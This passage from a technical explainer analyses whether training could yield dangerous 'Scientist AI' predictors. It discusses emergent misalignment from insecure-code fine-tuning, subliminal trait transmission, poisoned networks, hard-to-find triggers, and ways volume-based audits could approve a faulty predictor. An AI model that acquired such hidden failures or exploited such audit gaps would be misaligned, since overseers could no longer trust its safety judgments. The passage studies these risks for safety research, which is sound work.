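|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 13,800 | wrong |
| 15 million | 15,000 | 16,500 | wrong |
| 20 million | 20,000 | 16,800 | right |

The preference changes very abruptly. At 15 million examples, the odds still favour the wrong solution by about $e^{1,500}$ to 1, but at 20 million they favour the right one by about $e^{3,200}$ to 1. The formula leaves out smaller terms, but including them wouldn't change the result much here.

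The wrong solution stays favoured longest when its errors are on rare questions. In the earlier example, the bad answer was to questions with one millionth of the training weight, so the loss gap was only 0.0000016 nats. With the same complexity gap of 1,000, the wrong solution would be favoured until about 15 billion examples, and even with a complexity gap of 1, it would be favoured until about 10 million.

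Guaranteeing safety questions 1% of the training weight would help a lot if the predictor made this error on all of them. The loss gap would be 0.016 nats, and the wrong solution would win only up to about 850,000 examples. If the predictor made the error on only one safety question in 10,000, the wrong solution would still win up to about 15 billion examples.

None of this happens if the honest predictor is the simpler one, because loss and complexity then both favour it from the start. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the opposite for systems that have to follow complicated human values, since a shortcut that works in most cases can be much simpler than the full set of rules. An honest predictor doesn't have to adopt human values, but it must predict harms with many unusual causes, and a rule that covers only the familiar causes would probably be simpler.

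Developers can also reintroduce the problem after training. To run a network with fewer computing resources, they often remove some of its weights or store them less precisely, which tends to sacrifice some accuracy for simplicity. A safety case for the original predictor wouldn't automatically cover the compressed one.

All these figures are for Bayesian learning, and applying them to gradient descent requires a further argument. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the weights gradient descent finds aren't necessarily the most probable under the posterior. They suggest that more training steps may act like more examples, and cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simple solution that generalised, then moved to a more complex one that had memorised the training tasks. Gradient descent could also stay at a simple solution long after a Bayesian learner would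 have left it, so the 16.6 million examples can't be converted into a number of training steps.

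## Whether training can favour dangerous predictors that nothing rewards

Gradient descent reaches a loss band by a particular path, so it may find some kinds of predictor far more often than random sampling from the band would. The enrichment factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ bounds how much this can raise the share of dangerous predictors. Even if dangerous predictors are rare in every band, a safety case still needs a reason to believe that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small.

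### The argument from a missing signal

Bengio and colleagues compare searching for a predictor that reliably brings about a difficult harm to searching for a needle in a haystack. Finding such a predictor reliably requires some signal of how close the search is. Reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes could provide that signal, because a predictor that came closer to the outcome would earn a higher reward. Consequence-invariant training does not provide it, because the loss depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset.

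Training can still favour some predictors over others with the same loss, such as those with small weights. This makes a dangerous predictor more likely only if dangerous predictors have small weights more often than harmless ones do. Bengio and colleagues call such a correlation accidental and expect it to be weak, because the set of dangerous predictors is tiny and the quantities that guide training would have to contain information about which predictors are in it.

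Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar argument about goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this standard, even a classifier trained with double weight on one class has a preference. They want a "myopic" training signal that scores only the accuracy of the answer to the current question, so that no update depends on which outcomes anyone would like.

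The argument rules out the most obvious way for training to find dangerous predictors, but it doesn't limit how strong accidental correlations can be. A basketball coach who selects players for height will also get players with large feet, even without measuring their feet. Height and foot size are strongly correlated because they have common causes.

### What the optimizer can see

Appendix B of the 2026 paper gives the correlation a name and a formula. Let $F_{t,B}$ stand for the features that training can respond to in band $B$ at step $t$. They include the size of the gradients, the remaining errors, the curvature of the loss (how sharply it rises when the weights move) and the optimizer's internal state. Let $\mu_B$ be the initialization distribution within the band, and $\mathcal{A}$ the dangerous set. The feature-localization term is

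$$K_B(t) = \log \sup_{\phi} \frac{\mu_B(\mathcal{A} \mid F_{t,B} = \phi)}{\mu_B(\mathcal{A})}.$$

(The paper uses a version of the supremum that ignores feature values with probability zero.)

It is the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the largest dangerous share in any group of the band's initial population whose members have the same features, and the denominator is the dangerous share of that whole population.

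The paper assumes that training's preferences within a band depend only on these features. Training can then change how often each group comes up, but not the dangerous share within a group. No mixture of groups can have a larger dangerous share than the worst group, so

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B) \le e^{K_B(t)}\, \mu_B(\mathcal{A}).$$

For example, suppose one predictor in a billion in a band is dangerous. Suppose also that one in 1,000 predictors in the band is "flat", meaning that its loss has low curvature, but one in ten dangerous predictors is flat. The dangerous share among flat predictors is then $10^{-9} \times 0.1 / 0.001 = 10^{-7}$, which is 100 times the share in the band. Here $K_B(t)$ is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. Training that always returned flat predictors would multiply the chance of getting a dangerous one by 100, and training that returned them half the time would multiply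 it by about 50.

The authors point out that the worst group can make the bound pessimistic. The actual enrichment is an average, over the dangerous predictors, of how much training raises or lowers each one's probability. The authors expect consequence-invariant training to keep $K_B(t)$ modest, but don't claim it will be zero.

Whether the bound is useful depends on which features go into $F_{t,B}$. If the list is short, training probably depends on something that isn't on it, and the assumption fails. A real optimizer uses the whole gradient, which has one number for every weight. If the list included all of those numbers, almost every predictor would be in a group of its own. A group that contains only a dangerous predictor has a dangerous share of 100%, so the bound on the trained share would be 1. A small $K_B(t)$ therefore requires a short list that captures everything relevant about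 how training selects predictors, and the paper doesn't identify such a list for a real network.

Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ to grow at most roughly in proportion to $m$, the number of independent errors that the harm requires, and not with the vastly larger number of possible questions. This may not be enough, because when a harm requires errors of a fixed size, the rarity that comes from the geometry also grows only in proportion to $m$. In the earlier example where harmful squared errors were four times the typical ones, the exponent was about 0.81 per error, so a $K_B(t)$ of 0.81 per error would cancel the rarity completely. Training would only have to multiply the dangerous share by about 2.2 for each error, or by about $10^{35}$ for 100 errors.

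The paper suggests that developers might reduce enrichment by adding noise to training, which could dilute an accidental concentration on dangerous predictors. It leaves the effect on $C_{\text{bad}}$ to future work.

### Evidence that training follows volume

If training produced each kind of predictor about as often as random draws from the same band do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be close to 1. In some experiments on small networks, training comes close to this.

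Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random networks that happen to fit the same data. In their main experiment, a network had to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 new images. They repeated this a million times with new starting weights.

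There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label 100 images as odd or even. For each labelling that came up, the researchers compared how often the trained networks produced it with its probability among random networks that fit the training images. Drawing random networks until one fitted 10,000 images would have taken far too long, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

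The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the new images on average, and the Gaussian process mislabelled 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for photographs of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere, and for several other optimizers. In one test, adding a layer that helps with images made the most accurate labelling more probable in both the trained networks and the approximation to random ones. They concluded that most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

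Their results also support, on a small scale, multiplying error probabilities. Whether a network mislabelled one test image was roughly independent of whether it mislabelled another, so the product of the separate probabilities estimated the chance of several errors together well. But the images were ordinary digits, and a rare tendency that caused many errors at once would hardly have affected this result.

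In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. Their "guess-and-check" method draws every weight uniformly at random from between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies all the training examples correctly. They tested it with LeNet, a small, early image network, on two-class versions of standard image collections. They found that, with few training examples, the guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD.

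One of these tasks had only 16 training images. If a network's answers were coin tosses, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take about four billion. Real networks need fewer guesses because they tend to compute simple functions, but the number still rises too quickly for guessing to be practical on large datasets.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite further evidence that SGD isn't the main source of generalisation. Networks trained by gradient descent generalise even without random batches, and language models prefer simple patterns before any training. Theorists are still studying whether generalisation depends on the optimiser, as in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) and *Deep lifts* (2026), whose subtitle claims that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer".

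### What the agreement leaves out

The experiments measured common predictors rather than the rare ones that $C_{\text{bad}}$ concerns. In the main experiment by Mingard and colleagues, 913 labellings appeared under both methods. They made up 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples but only 97.70% of the trained networks. The other 2.3% of trained networks produced labellings that never appeared in a million samples from the Gaussian process.

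We can estimate the total probability of those missing labellings under the Gaussian process with a standard method, which divides the number of labellings that came up exactly once by the number of samples. Only about 400 samples fell outside the 913 shared labellings, so at most about 1,300 labellings can have come up once, and the missing labellings had a total probability of at most about 0.13%. Since 2.3% of the trained networks produced them, training seems to have made them at least 17 times more common, although nothing rewarded them. Part of the difference may arise because the Gaussian process only approximates a network of finite width.

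A factor of 17 would be harmless if dangerous predictors were rare enough, but the factor could be much larger for rarer groups of predictors. Suppose training matched random sampling except that one run in a million returned a dangerous predictor. An experiment like this one couldn't reliably detect the difference. But if the dangerous share was $10^{-20}$ at initialization, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be about $10^{14}$. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often SGD finds labellings with many errors, and could only conjecture that the agreement between SGD and random sampling extends to those labellings.

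Theoretical approximations of training can also miss some of its results. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Mingard and colleagues drew ten million samples from this approximation and trained a million real networks. Only 65.8% of the trained networks produced a labelling that appeared among the samples.

In some cases, gradient descent is also known to select solutions in ways that volume does not predict. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, presents the view that gradient-based training itself tends to find solutions that generalise well. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists results of this kind. With squared loss, gradient descent favours small weights. With logistic loss, it approaches solutions with a large margin, meaning the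 boundary between two classes is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The preference for large margins can make some solutions far more common than they are among random weights that fit the data. Suppose a line through the origin separates two groups of points, and could turn through 90 degrees without misclassifying any of them. Random weights that fit the data might give directions spread evenly over those 90 degrees. With logistic loss, gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin. Once every run ends within 0.01 degrees of it, training has multiplied the share of solutions in that range by 4,500. If the same happened independently in 20 directions, the factor would be about $10^{73}$.

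Large margins usually make a classifier more robust, so we have no general reason to expect them to be dangerous. But the example shows that $C_{\text{bad}}$ isn't automatically small when nothing rewards a dangerous set. We need to know which properties training favours and whether dangerous predictors have them.

A preference for small weights could plausibly favour dangerous predictors. The safety filter can fail through a simple fault, where the network ignores the effect of releasing an answer. A network with this fault doesn't need the weights that an honest network uses to connect a release to a harm. Other things equal, a training method that favours small weights would therefore favour the fault. The loss favours the honest network, but this effect can be very weak when the harms are rare, as the earlier calculations showed.

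The theory of inductive bias offers little help with questions like this. *qapr 4 inductive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers can easily rank functions by frequency, meaning how rapidly the output varies with the input. It's much harder to rank them by how fond of geese a network would become from learning them.

### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence that training can produce broad changes without rewarding them. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The training examples covered only the narrow coding task, so nothing in training rewarded the wider behaviour.

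A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer depend on two weights, one for a feature that is active in every subject with strength 3, and one for a feature that is active only in coding with strength 1. Fine-tuning has to raise the log-odds in coding by 10. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so it raises the shared weight by 3 and the coding weight by 1, which gives $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$.

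In every other subject, the log-odds rise by 9. If the chance of a harmful answer there was one in 22,000, it is now about 27%. Raising only the coding weight by 10 would have fitted the examples equally well and left the other subjects unchanged. But the squared changes in the weights would then add up to 100 instead of 10, and gradient descent from this starting point makes the smaller change.

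*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites several studies that look for such shared features in real models, including work on "persona features" and on a model's character as a hidden variable. It also cites a 2026 conference paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. That title fits the simple model, in which the narrow solution exists but requires a larger change.

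This evidence could be a reason to doubt that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, rather than that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. If broadly misaligned solutions leave more weights free than narrow ones do, they may also be more common among random networks with the same loss. Training that followed volume would then find them without any enrichment. Evidence that training follows volume therefore supports a safety case only if dangerous predictors have little volume.

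The effect is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned, but that small changes in the training data strongly affected the result. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

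This fragility makes it hard to predict how strong the effect will be in a new system. But it isn't very reassuring about accidental correlations. Training can respond to the length of an answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is harmful, yet length largely determined how quickly the misalignment seemed to disappear.

Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data don't seem to contain the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experimental design that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers give one language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, or even begins an answer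 with "Purrfect!"

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another small model, Gemma-3-4B. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a network's weights, and a routine choice of training method can determine whether a model acquires a trait that nobody rewarded.

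A short calculation suggests why unrelated data can transmit a trait. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change $\delta$, which includes whatever makes the teacher favour cats. On any set of inputs, their outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student is trained to copy the teacher's outputs under squared loss, its first gradient step is proportional to $J^\top J \delta$. The inner product of this step with $\delta$ is proportional to $\|J\delta\|^2$, which is never negative.

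So the student's first step never moves it against the teacher's overall change, whatever the inputs are about. The step could still consist entirely of parts of $\delta$ that have nothing to do with cats. The calculation also works only if the two models start from nearly the same weights. If the weights are very different, $\delta$ isn't small and the approximation fails.

### What carries over to a predictor trained on attributed statements

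These experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't measure $C_{\text{bad}}$, which compares trained predictors with random ones in the same loss band. The Scientist AI design also differs from the tested models in several ways that should help.

Bengio and colleagues specify that the predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model, so it has no already-learned characters for training to bring out. It will have to learn about malicious people to predict what they write, so it may develop similar internal features, but its training data attach those features to particular sources.

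The attribution changes what the model is trained to do. When developers fine-tune a language model on insecure code, they train it to produce insecure code. The Scientist AI would receive the same code as a record that a certain person published it on a certain date. The record is evidence about the author, who may be careless or malicious. Whether the code is safe is a separate question, and the correct answer is no. Learning to predict what careless programmers write shouldn't make the predictor worse at judging whether code is safe.

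However, although the records distinguish the two questions, the network uses many of the same weights for both, and only training can make it keep them separate. In the simple model above, training on one subject changed answers in another because the subjects shared a feature. Suppose companies write thousands of reports claiming that a product release had no effect on safety, and many of them are wrong. The predictor should learn that companies write such reports. If it learns this partly through a feature that also lowers its own estimates of the effects of releases, its safety filter will become too lenient.

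The objective gives some weight to every question, including factual questions about releases. In the simple model, adding examples from other subjects that required no change would have pushed gradient descent towards the narrow solution. The Scientist AI is similarly protected wherever training samples enough factual questions and the computed loss gives the right target. This protection is weakest for rare harms that few records describe.

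Subliminal learning could arise within the design itself. During training, the predictor learns partly from truth values that it has given to the Explainer's unobserved statements, so it is partly its own teacher, and teacher and student have the same starting weights. If it comes to underrate some kind of harm, that tendency will affect the values from which it later learns. Real observations should correct this where they are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues also allow later datasets to include records of earlier predictors' answers. Drawing new starting weights for each predictor would make these records less likely to pass on such a tendency, because the calculation above depends on shared starting weights.

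They propose one experiment that would partly remove the differences: fine-tuning a pretrained language model on attributed statements with the Scientist AI objective. This would be cheaper than training from random weights, but the resulting predictor could inherit characters and habits from the language model. A bad result might therefore come from the starting model, and a good one wouldn't show what happens when training starts from random weights.

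### Whether a network can treat relabelled futures alike

The formal version of consequence invariance is supposed to strengthen the case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$. It uses the relabellings of the future introduced earlier, such as swapping heads and tails on every later coin toss. For a relabelling $\sigma$, $\sigma Q$ denotes the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ answers the version relabelled by $\sigma$.

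In this notation, Definition 5.2 requires $Q = \sigma Q$ of a consequence-invariant predictor and $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$ of a consequence-invariant objective. For training, a step from any predictor $Q$ to any other predictor $Q'$ must be as likely as the relabelled step:

$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$

The protection this gives depends on how many relabellings there are. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves around a circle of $K$ positions, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting position. Relabelling the draw can turn any position into any other, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat all the positions alike and can't steer the number towards one of them. But if the past already determines an outcome, no relabelling changes it, and the definition doesn't restrict the predictor's answers about it.

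An objective can plausibly meet this requirement. The posterior gives a question and its relabelled version the same answer. If training also gives the two versions equal weight and uses the same loss for both, swapping them leaves the total loss unchanged. Bengio and colleagues write that equal weighting would satisfy their requirement automatically.

But the requirement also covers the training process, which creates a tension the paper doesn't address. This is an inference from the paper's definition and from how neural networks learn. A network learns by changing weights that many questions share, and which questions share them depends on the questions' wording and the network's architecture. A relabelling can swap two futures that are indistinguishable under the prior but represented very differently in the network.

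Suppose a predictor gives log-odds of 0 to both heads and tails for a coin toss next year. The next training batch consists of old medical records, which often contain the word "heads" but rarely "tails". Because the network reuses its representation of a word, the update might raise the log-odds of heads to 0.1 and leave tails at 0. The predictor was symmetric before the update, so the formal rule requires the mirror image, with tails at 0.1 and heads at 0, to be equally likely. But if the first result has a probability of 90%, the mirror image can have a probability of at most 10%, so the training process breaks the rule even though no part of the objective depends on how the coin lands.

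This error is harmless, and further training would correct it, but similar errors could matter more. Past records describe many ordinary actions that turned out well, often in similar words. A network might therefore underestimate the probability of any future harm that people describe in those words, even if the prior and the data make it as probable as an alternative that sounds more alarming. Such errors would all favour releasing too much.

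The main theorem doesn't depend on formal invariance, because its proof uses only $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$. The proof of the bound with $K_B(t)$ doesn't use the symmetry either. Formal invariance matters as a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small, and this reason is weaker if ordinary networks violate the invariance at every update. Such violations don't affect the informal rule against rewarding consequences, since developers can still follow it exactly.

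According to the paper, a relaxed version of the formal requirement may eventually be necessary. One possibility is to limit how much more likely an update can be than its mirror image. The limit would have to be very strict, because small differences can compound over a long run. If an update can be 1.00001 times as likely as its mirror image at each step, then after a million steps one path can be about 22,000 times as likely as its mirror image.

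Developers could also enforce some of the symmetry directly, by averaging the network's answers over a question and its relabelled versions. In the coin example, the predictor would then give the same answer for heads and tails whatever it had learned about the words. But this works only for relabellings that someone can write down as questions. Bengio and colleagues expect many relabellings to be complicated, because swapping one event usually means changing everything that follows from it.

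## Tests that could support or refute the claim

Nobody has measured the dangerous fraction or the enrichment factor for any design, and measuring them may never be feasible for large predictors. But the arguments that these values are small depend on claims about how networks behave, and developers can test many of those claims on smaller networks.

Most of the tests need a way to tell whether a predictor is dangerous. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, that depends on probabilities under the posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic dataset. But in a toy world described by 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can list all of the possible states (about a million), calculate the exact posterior and compare a predictor's answers with it. Early experiments would have to use toy worlds like this or replace danger with a stand-in, such as a specified fault in the safety filter.

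### LawZero's protocol

Bengio and colleagues sketch a way to refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare in Remark 5.29 of their 2026 paper. Researchers would record the losses of many randomly drawn networks and of many networks trained from independent random starts. They would then search narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors, especially the bands where training tends to end. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

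With random networks, the test is to count how many in a given loss band are dangerous. If 30 out of 10,000 are, the share is about 0.3%, which rules out an $R_{\text{shell}}$ of one in a million. But almost all random networks have a high loss, so we learn little from the count about the bands from which a developer would choose a predictor.

Trained networks do reach those bands, but counting the dangerous ones tests only the product $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. If 3 out of 300 trained predictors are dangerous, the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 3%. The theorem's bound is this product and can't be lower than the true rate, so it is probably at least 0.2%. This result would refute a claimed bound of one in a million, but it wouldn't show which of the two factors was underestimated.

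Changing the optimizer could help separate them, because $R_{\text{shell}}$ depends on the network, its initialization and the objective, but not on how training proceeds. If adding noise to training cut the dangerous share within one band from 1% to 0.01%, the training method must affect that share, either because the original method favours dangerous predictors or because the noisy one avoids them.

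Adversarial search is harder to interpret, because a program that finds one dangerous network can produce a thousand more by slightly changing that network's weights. The count may therefore reflect only how long the search ran. The search shows that dangerous predictors exist at that loss, which the theorem allows. This is evidence against a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ only when combined with an estimate of how much of the band those predictors occupy.

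Remark B.1 proposes a test of whether training could favour dangerous predictors by accident. Researchers would check whether the features that training responds to, such as gradients or curvature, predict which networks within one loss band are dangerous. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 networks in a band have a fault that stands in for danger, and that 40 of the 500 flattest networks have it. The fault then occurs in 8% of the flattest networks but 1% of the whole band, so a training method that picked at random from the flattest networks would return a faulty one eight times as often as a method that picked at random from the whole band.

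Finding no feature that predicts the fault would offer limited reassurance, because researchers can only study faults that are common enough to find, and for those the possible increase is relatively small. A fault that 1% of networks have can become at most 100 times as common, since no share exceeds 100%, whereas a fault that one network in $10^{12}$ has could become a trillion times as common. Researchers would also have to take the features from networks drawn at random within the band, because the relation between flatness and danger may differ among trained networks.

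Probes of this kind can refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small but cannot certify it, so for certification Bengio and colleagues look to arguments about structure or to calibrated sampling from the loss bands.

### What a clean set of runs can rule out

If the true rate of dangerous predictors is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs produce none is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. This falls to 5% when $pN = \ln 20 \approx 3$. If $N$ runs produce no dangerous predictor, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/N$. With 300 runs, we could only say that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take three million runs, which would cost \$3 billion at \$1,000 per run.

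The calculation assumes that testers recognise every dangerous predictor. If they recognise only a fraction $s$, the limit becomes $3/(sN)$. With 300 clean runs, an audit that catches half of the dangerous predictors raises the limit from 1% to 2%. An audit that catches one in a hundred raises it to 100%, so the test rules out nothing.

The limit also applies only to one training recipe. Runs that differ only in their random seed share the same dataset, code and network design, so a flaw in any of these can affect all 300. If the runs are spread evenly over ten loss bands, each band contains only 30 runs, so the limit for each band is about 10%.

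Clean runs can still rule out some ways the safety argument could be wrong. Suppose we start out undecided about whether dangerous predictors are vanishingly rare or training produces them 5% of the time. At a rate of 5%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about one in five million, so observing them would nearly rule out that rate. But if the alternative is a rate of one in 10,000, the chance of 300 clean runs is 97%, and we learn almost nothing from them.

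No feasible number of runs can distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from one in $10^{14}$, so that distinction has to rest on an argument about structure. Experiments can test the argument where rates are high enough to measure.

### Checking the structure where it is visible

The main structural argument is that harm requires many errors and that each extra error makes the combination rarer. Researchers could test this with artificial harms that require one, two, three or four errors. If each error occurs in 10% of the networks in a band and the errors have separate causes, the harms should occur in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of those networks.

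Now suppose that one network in 1,000 also has a single fault that causes all the errors at once. Among 10,000 networks, about 11 would then make all four errors, instead of 1. The share would stop falling at about 0.1%, however many errors the harm required. A curve that levels off like this would count strongly against estimates like the $10^{-20{,}000}$ in the chatbot example.

A curve that keeps falling would support the argument only over the range tested. A common cause of errors present in one network in a million would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 10,000 networks, but it would still determine the risk of a harm that required 10,000 errors.

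### From small models to large ones

Developers can afford hundreds of runs only for small models, so they also need a reason to expect the results to hold for large ones. A trend that researchers find only after training the larger models is weak evidence, because with enough faults and measures to choose from, some will show a reassuring trend by chance. A forecast is much more convincing if researchers register it before training those models and it proves correct at several sizes.

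The test must be able to refute the forecast. Suppose 4% of networks with a million weights have some fault, 2% of those with ten million, and 1% of those with 100 million. Continuing the trend gives 0.5% at a billion weights. In 300 runs at that size, we would expect one or two cases, with a 22% chance of seeing none. If the share had stayed at 1%, we would expect three cases, so 300 runs are too few to tell whether the trend has continued. In 3,000 runs, we would expect 15 cases if the trend had continued and 30 if the share had stayed at 1%, which are easy to tell apart. The researchers should also register the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure.

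Forecasts that have been accurate for small networks can fail abruptly for larger ones. Networks too small to plan can't contain an inner optimizer that plans, so a smooth trend among them gives no information about what happens once planning appears. The experiment should therefore include networks both too small and large enough to have each ability that the safety argument depends on. If an ability appears only in the largest model, which a company trains once, nobody can test the forecast where it matters most.

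### Measuring volume around a trained network

Very rare kinds of network are unlikely to appear in a random sample, so counting can't show how rare they are. Researchers can sometimes estimate how rare a given network is without sampling one like it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random initialization produces nearby weights that give almost the same answers.

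Their method picks random directions in the space of weights. In each direction, it finds how far the weights can move before the network's answers differ from the original ones by more than a set amount, on average 0.01 nats. If $r(u)$ is this distance in direction $u$ and the network has $n$ weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of

$$r(u)^n.$$

The large exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction that allows 1% more movement contributes about $10^{4321}$ times as much. A few long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never hits them. Scherlis and Belrose use records the optimizer already keeps to sample more often from directions in which the answers probably change slowly, then correct for the uneven sampling. They also weight each point by its probability under the initialization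 distribution, because some weights have no effect and would otherwise make the volume infinite.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the researchers estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They also compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each, one of which they had "poisoned" by rewarding it for failing on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, even though they measured volume without using those images. The difference also appeared on training images, where the two networks behaved alike. For about the first 30,000 steps of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume.

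Researchers could also compare the volumes of an honest predictor and a dangerous one with the same loss. A much smaller volume for the dangerous predictor would be some evidence that predictors of its kind are rare, while a volume as large as the honest one's would cast doubt on that claim.

The estimates are still far too rough to give a value for $R_{\text{shell}}$. An error of 0.1% in Pythia's exponent would change the probability by 360,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their figures are to the true volumes. The method also covers only the region around one network, but calculating $R_{\text{shell}}$ requires the totals for all dangerous networks in a band and for the band itself.

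Another difficulty is that wrong answers to rare questions barely change the average loss. In the earlier example, a badly wrong answer to questions with one millionth of the weight raised it by 0.0000016 nats. That is thousands of times smaller than the 0.01 nats that define the region, so an honest predictor's region could include many dangerous predictors. Tightening the limit doesn't solve this, because rounding errors already spoil the estimate at about 0.000001 nats. Measuring changes only on the safety filter's questions would be better.

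Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. Their evidence is that a network trained to fail was more complex than a normal one. But a predictor whose filter ignores the effect of releasing an answer may be less complex than an honest one and have a larger volume. An auditor who looked for suspiciously small volumes would then approve it.

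They also propose, as future work, estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. That volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behaviour, so the estimate would bear directly on the quantity the theorem tries to bound.

### Rare answers from a single predictor

A predictor can also be dangerous because of answers it almost never gives. Suppose it wrongly calls a harmful release safe on one question in a billion. A test with a million questions has only a 0.1% chance of including one of these questions, but the predictor will make the error about ten times if it answers ten billion. This error rate is a probability over questions for one trained predictor. It can help testers decide whether that predictor is dangerous, but it can't measure $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$, which concern probabilities over predictors.

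Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability that a particular token (word fragment) would be a model's top prediction for the next token, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find these events.

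One approach is importance sampling. Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million. If we sample inputs so that it occurs in one in ten, and count each occurrence as only 1/100,000, the average is still one in a million, but we need far fewer samples. The difficulty is finding inputs that contain the trigger.

The other approach estimates the probability from the model's internal activations without finding such an input. In its better version, Wu and Hilton split each recorded activation into two parts and recombine the parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the method assumes the two parts vary independently.

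Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The form that treats each input token separately did better on the smaller models, while the form that allows for interactions between tokens did better on the larger ones. Comparing them only on the one-layer model would therefore have led to the wrong choice for the four-layer model.

Searching for triggers can also fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. If a predictor's errors depended on a trigger that was similarly hard to find, any test that has to find the trigger first would miss them.

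Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero. They also object that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do for a real system. Their own method starts with a sample of activations, keeps those closest to producing the event, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. This breaks a probability of one in a billion into nine steps of one in ten each.

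When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method outperformed the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety reviewer would usually prefer overestimates to underestimates. But recombination's overestimates come from a false assumption about independence, which doesn't guarantee that the next estimate will also be too high.

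All of this work is on very small models and single tokens. To use it on a Scientist AI, researchers would have to define the rare event as a wrong answer, which requires knowing the right answer. They could do this for code with a planted security flaw, but could hardly do it for psychological harm that develops slowly.

The stepwise method could in principle estimate the dangerous fraction too, if researchers applied it to weights instead of activations. They would draw 1,000 random networks, keep the 100 with the lowest loss, refill the group with altered copies whose loss stays below the highest among those 100, and repeat. Each round keeps the best tenth, so after 20 rounds the group would represent the best $10^{-20}$ of random networks. Further rounds could select for underestimating harm. If the dangerous share were $10^{-12}$, estimating it would take about 12 more rounds instead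 of a sample of a trillion networks.

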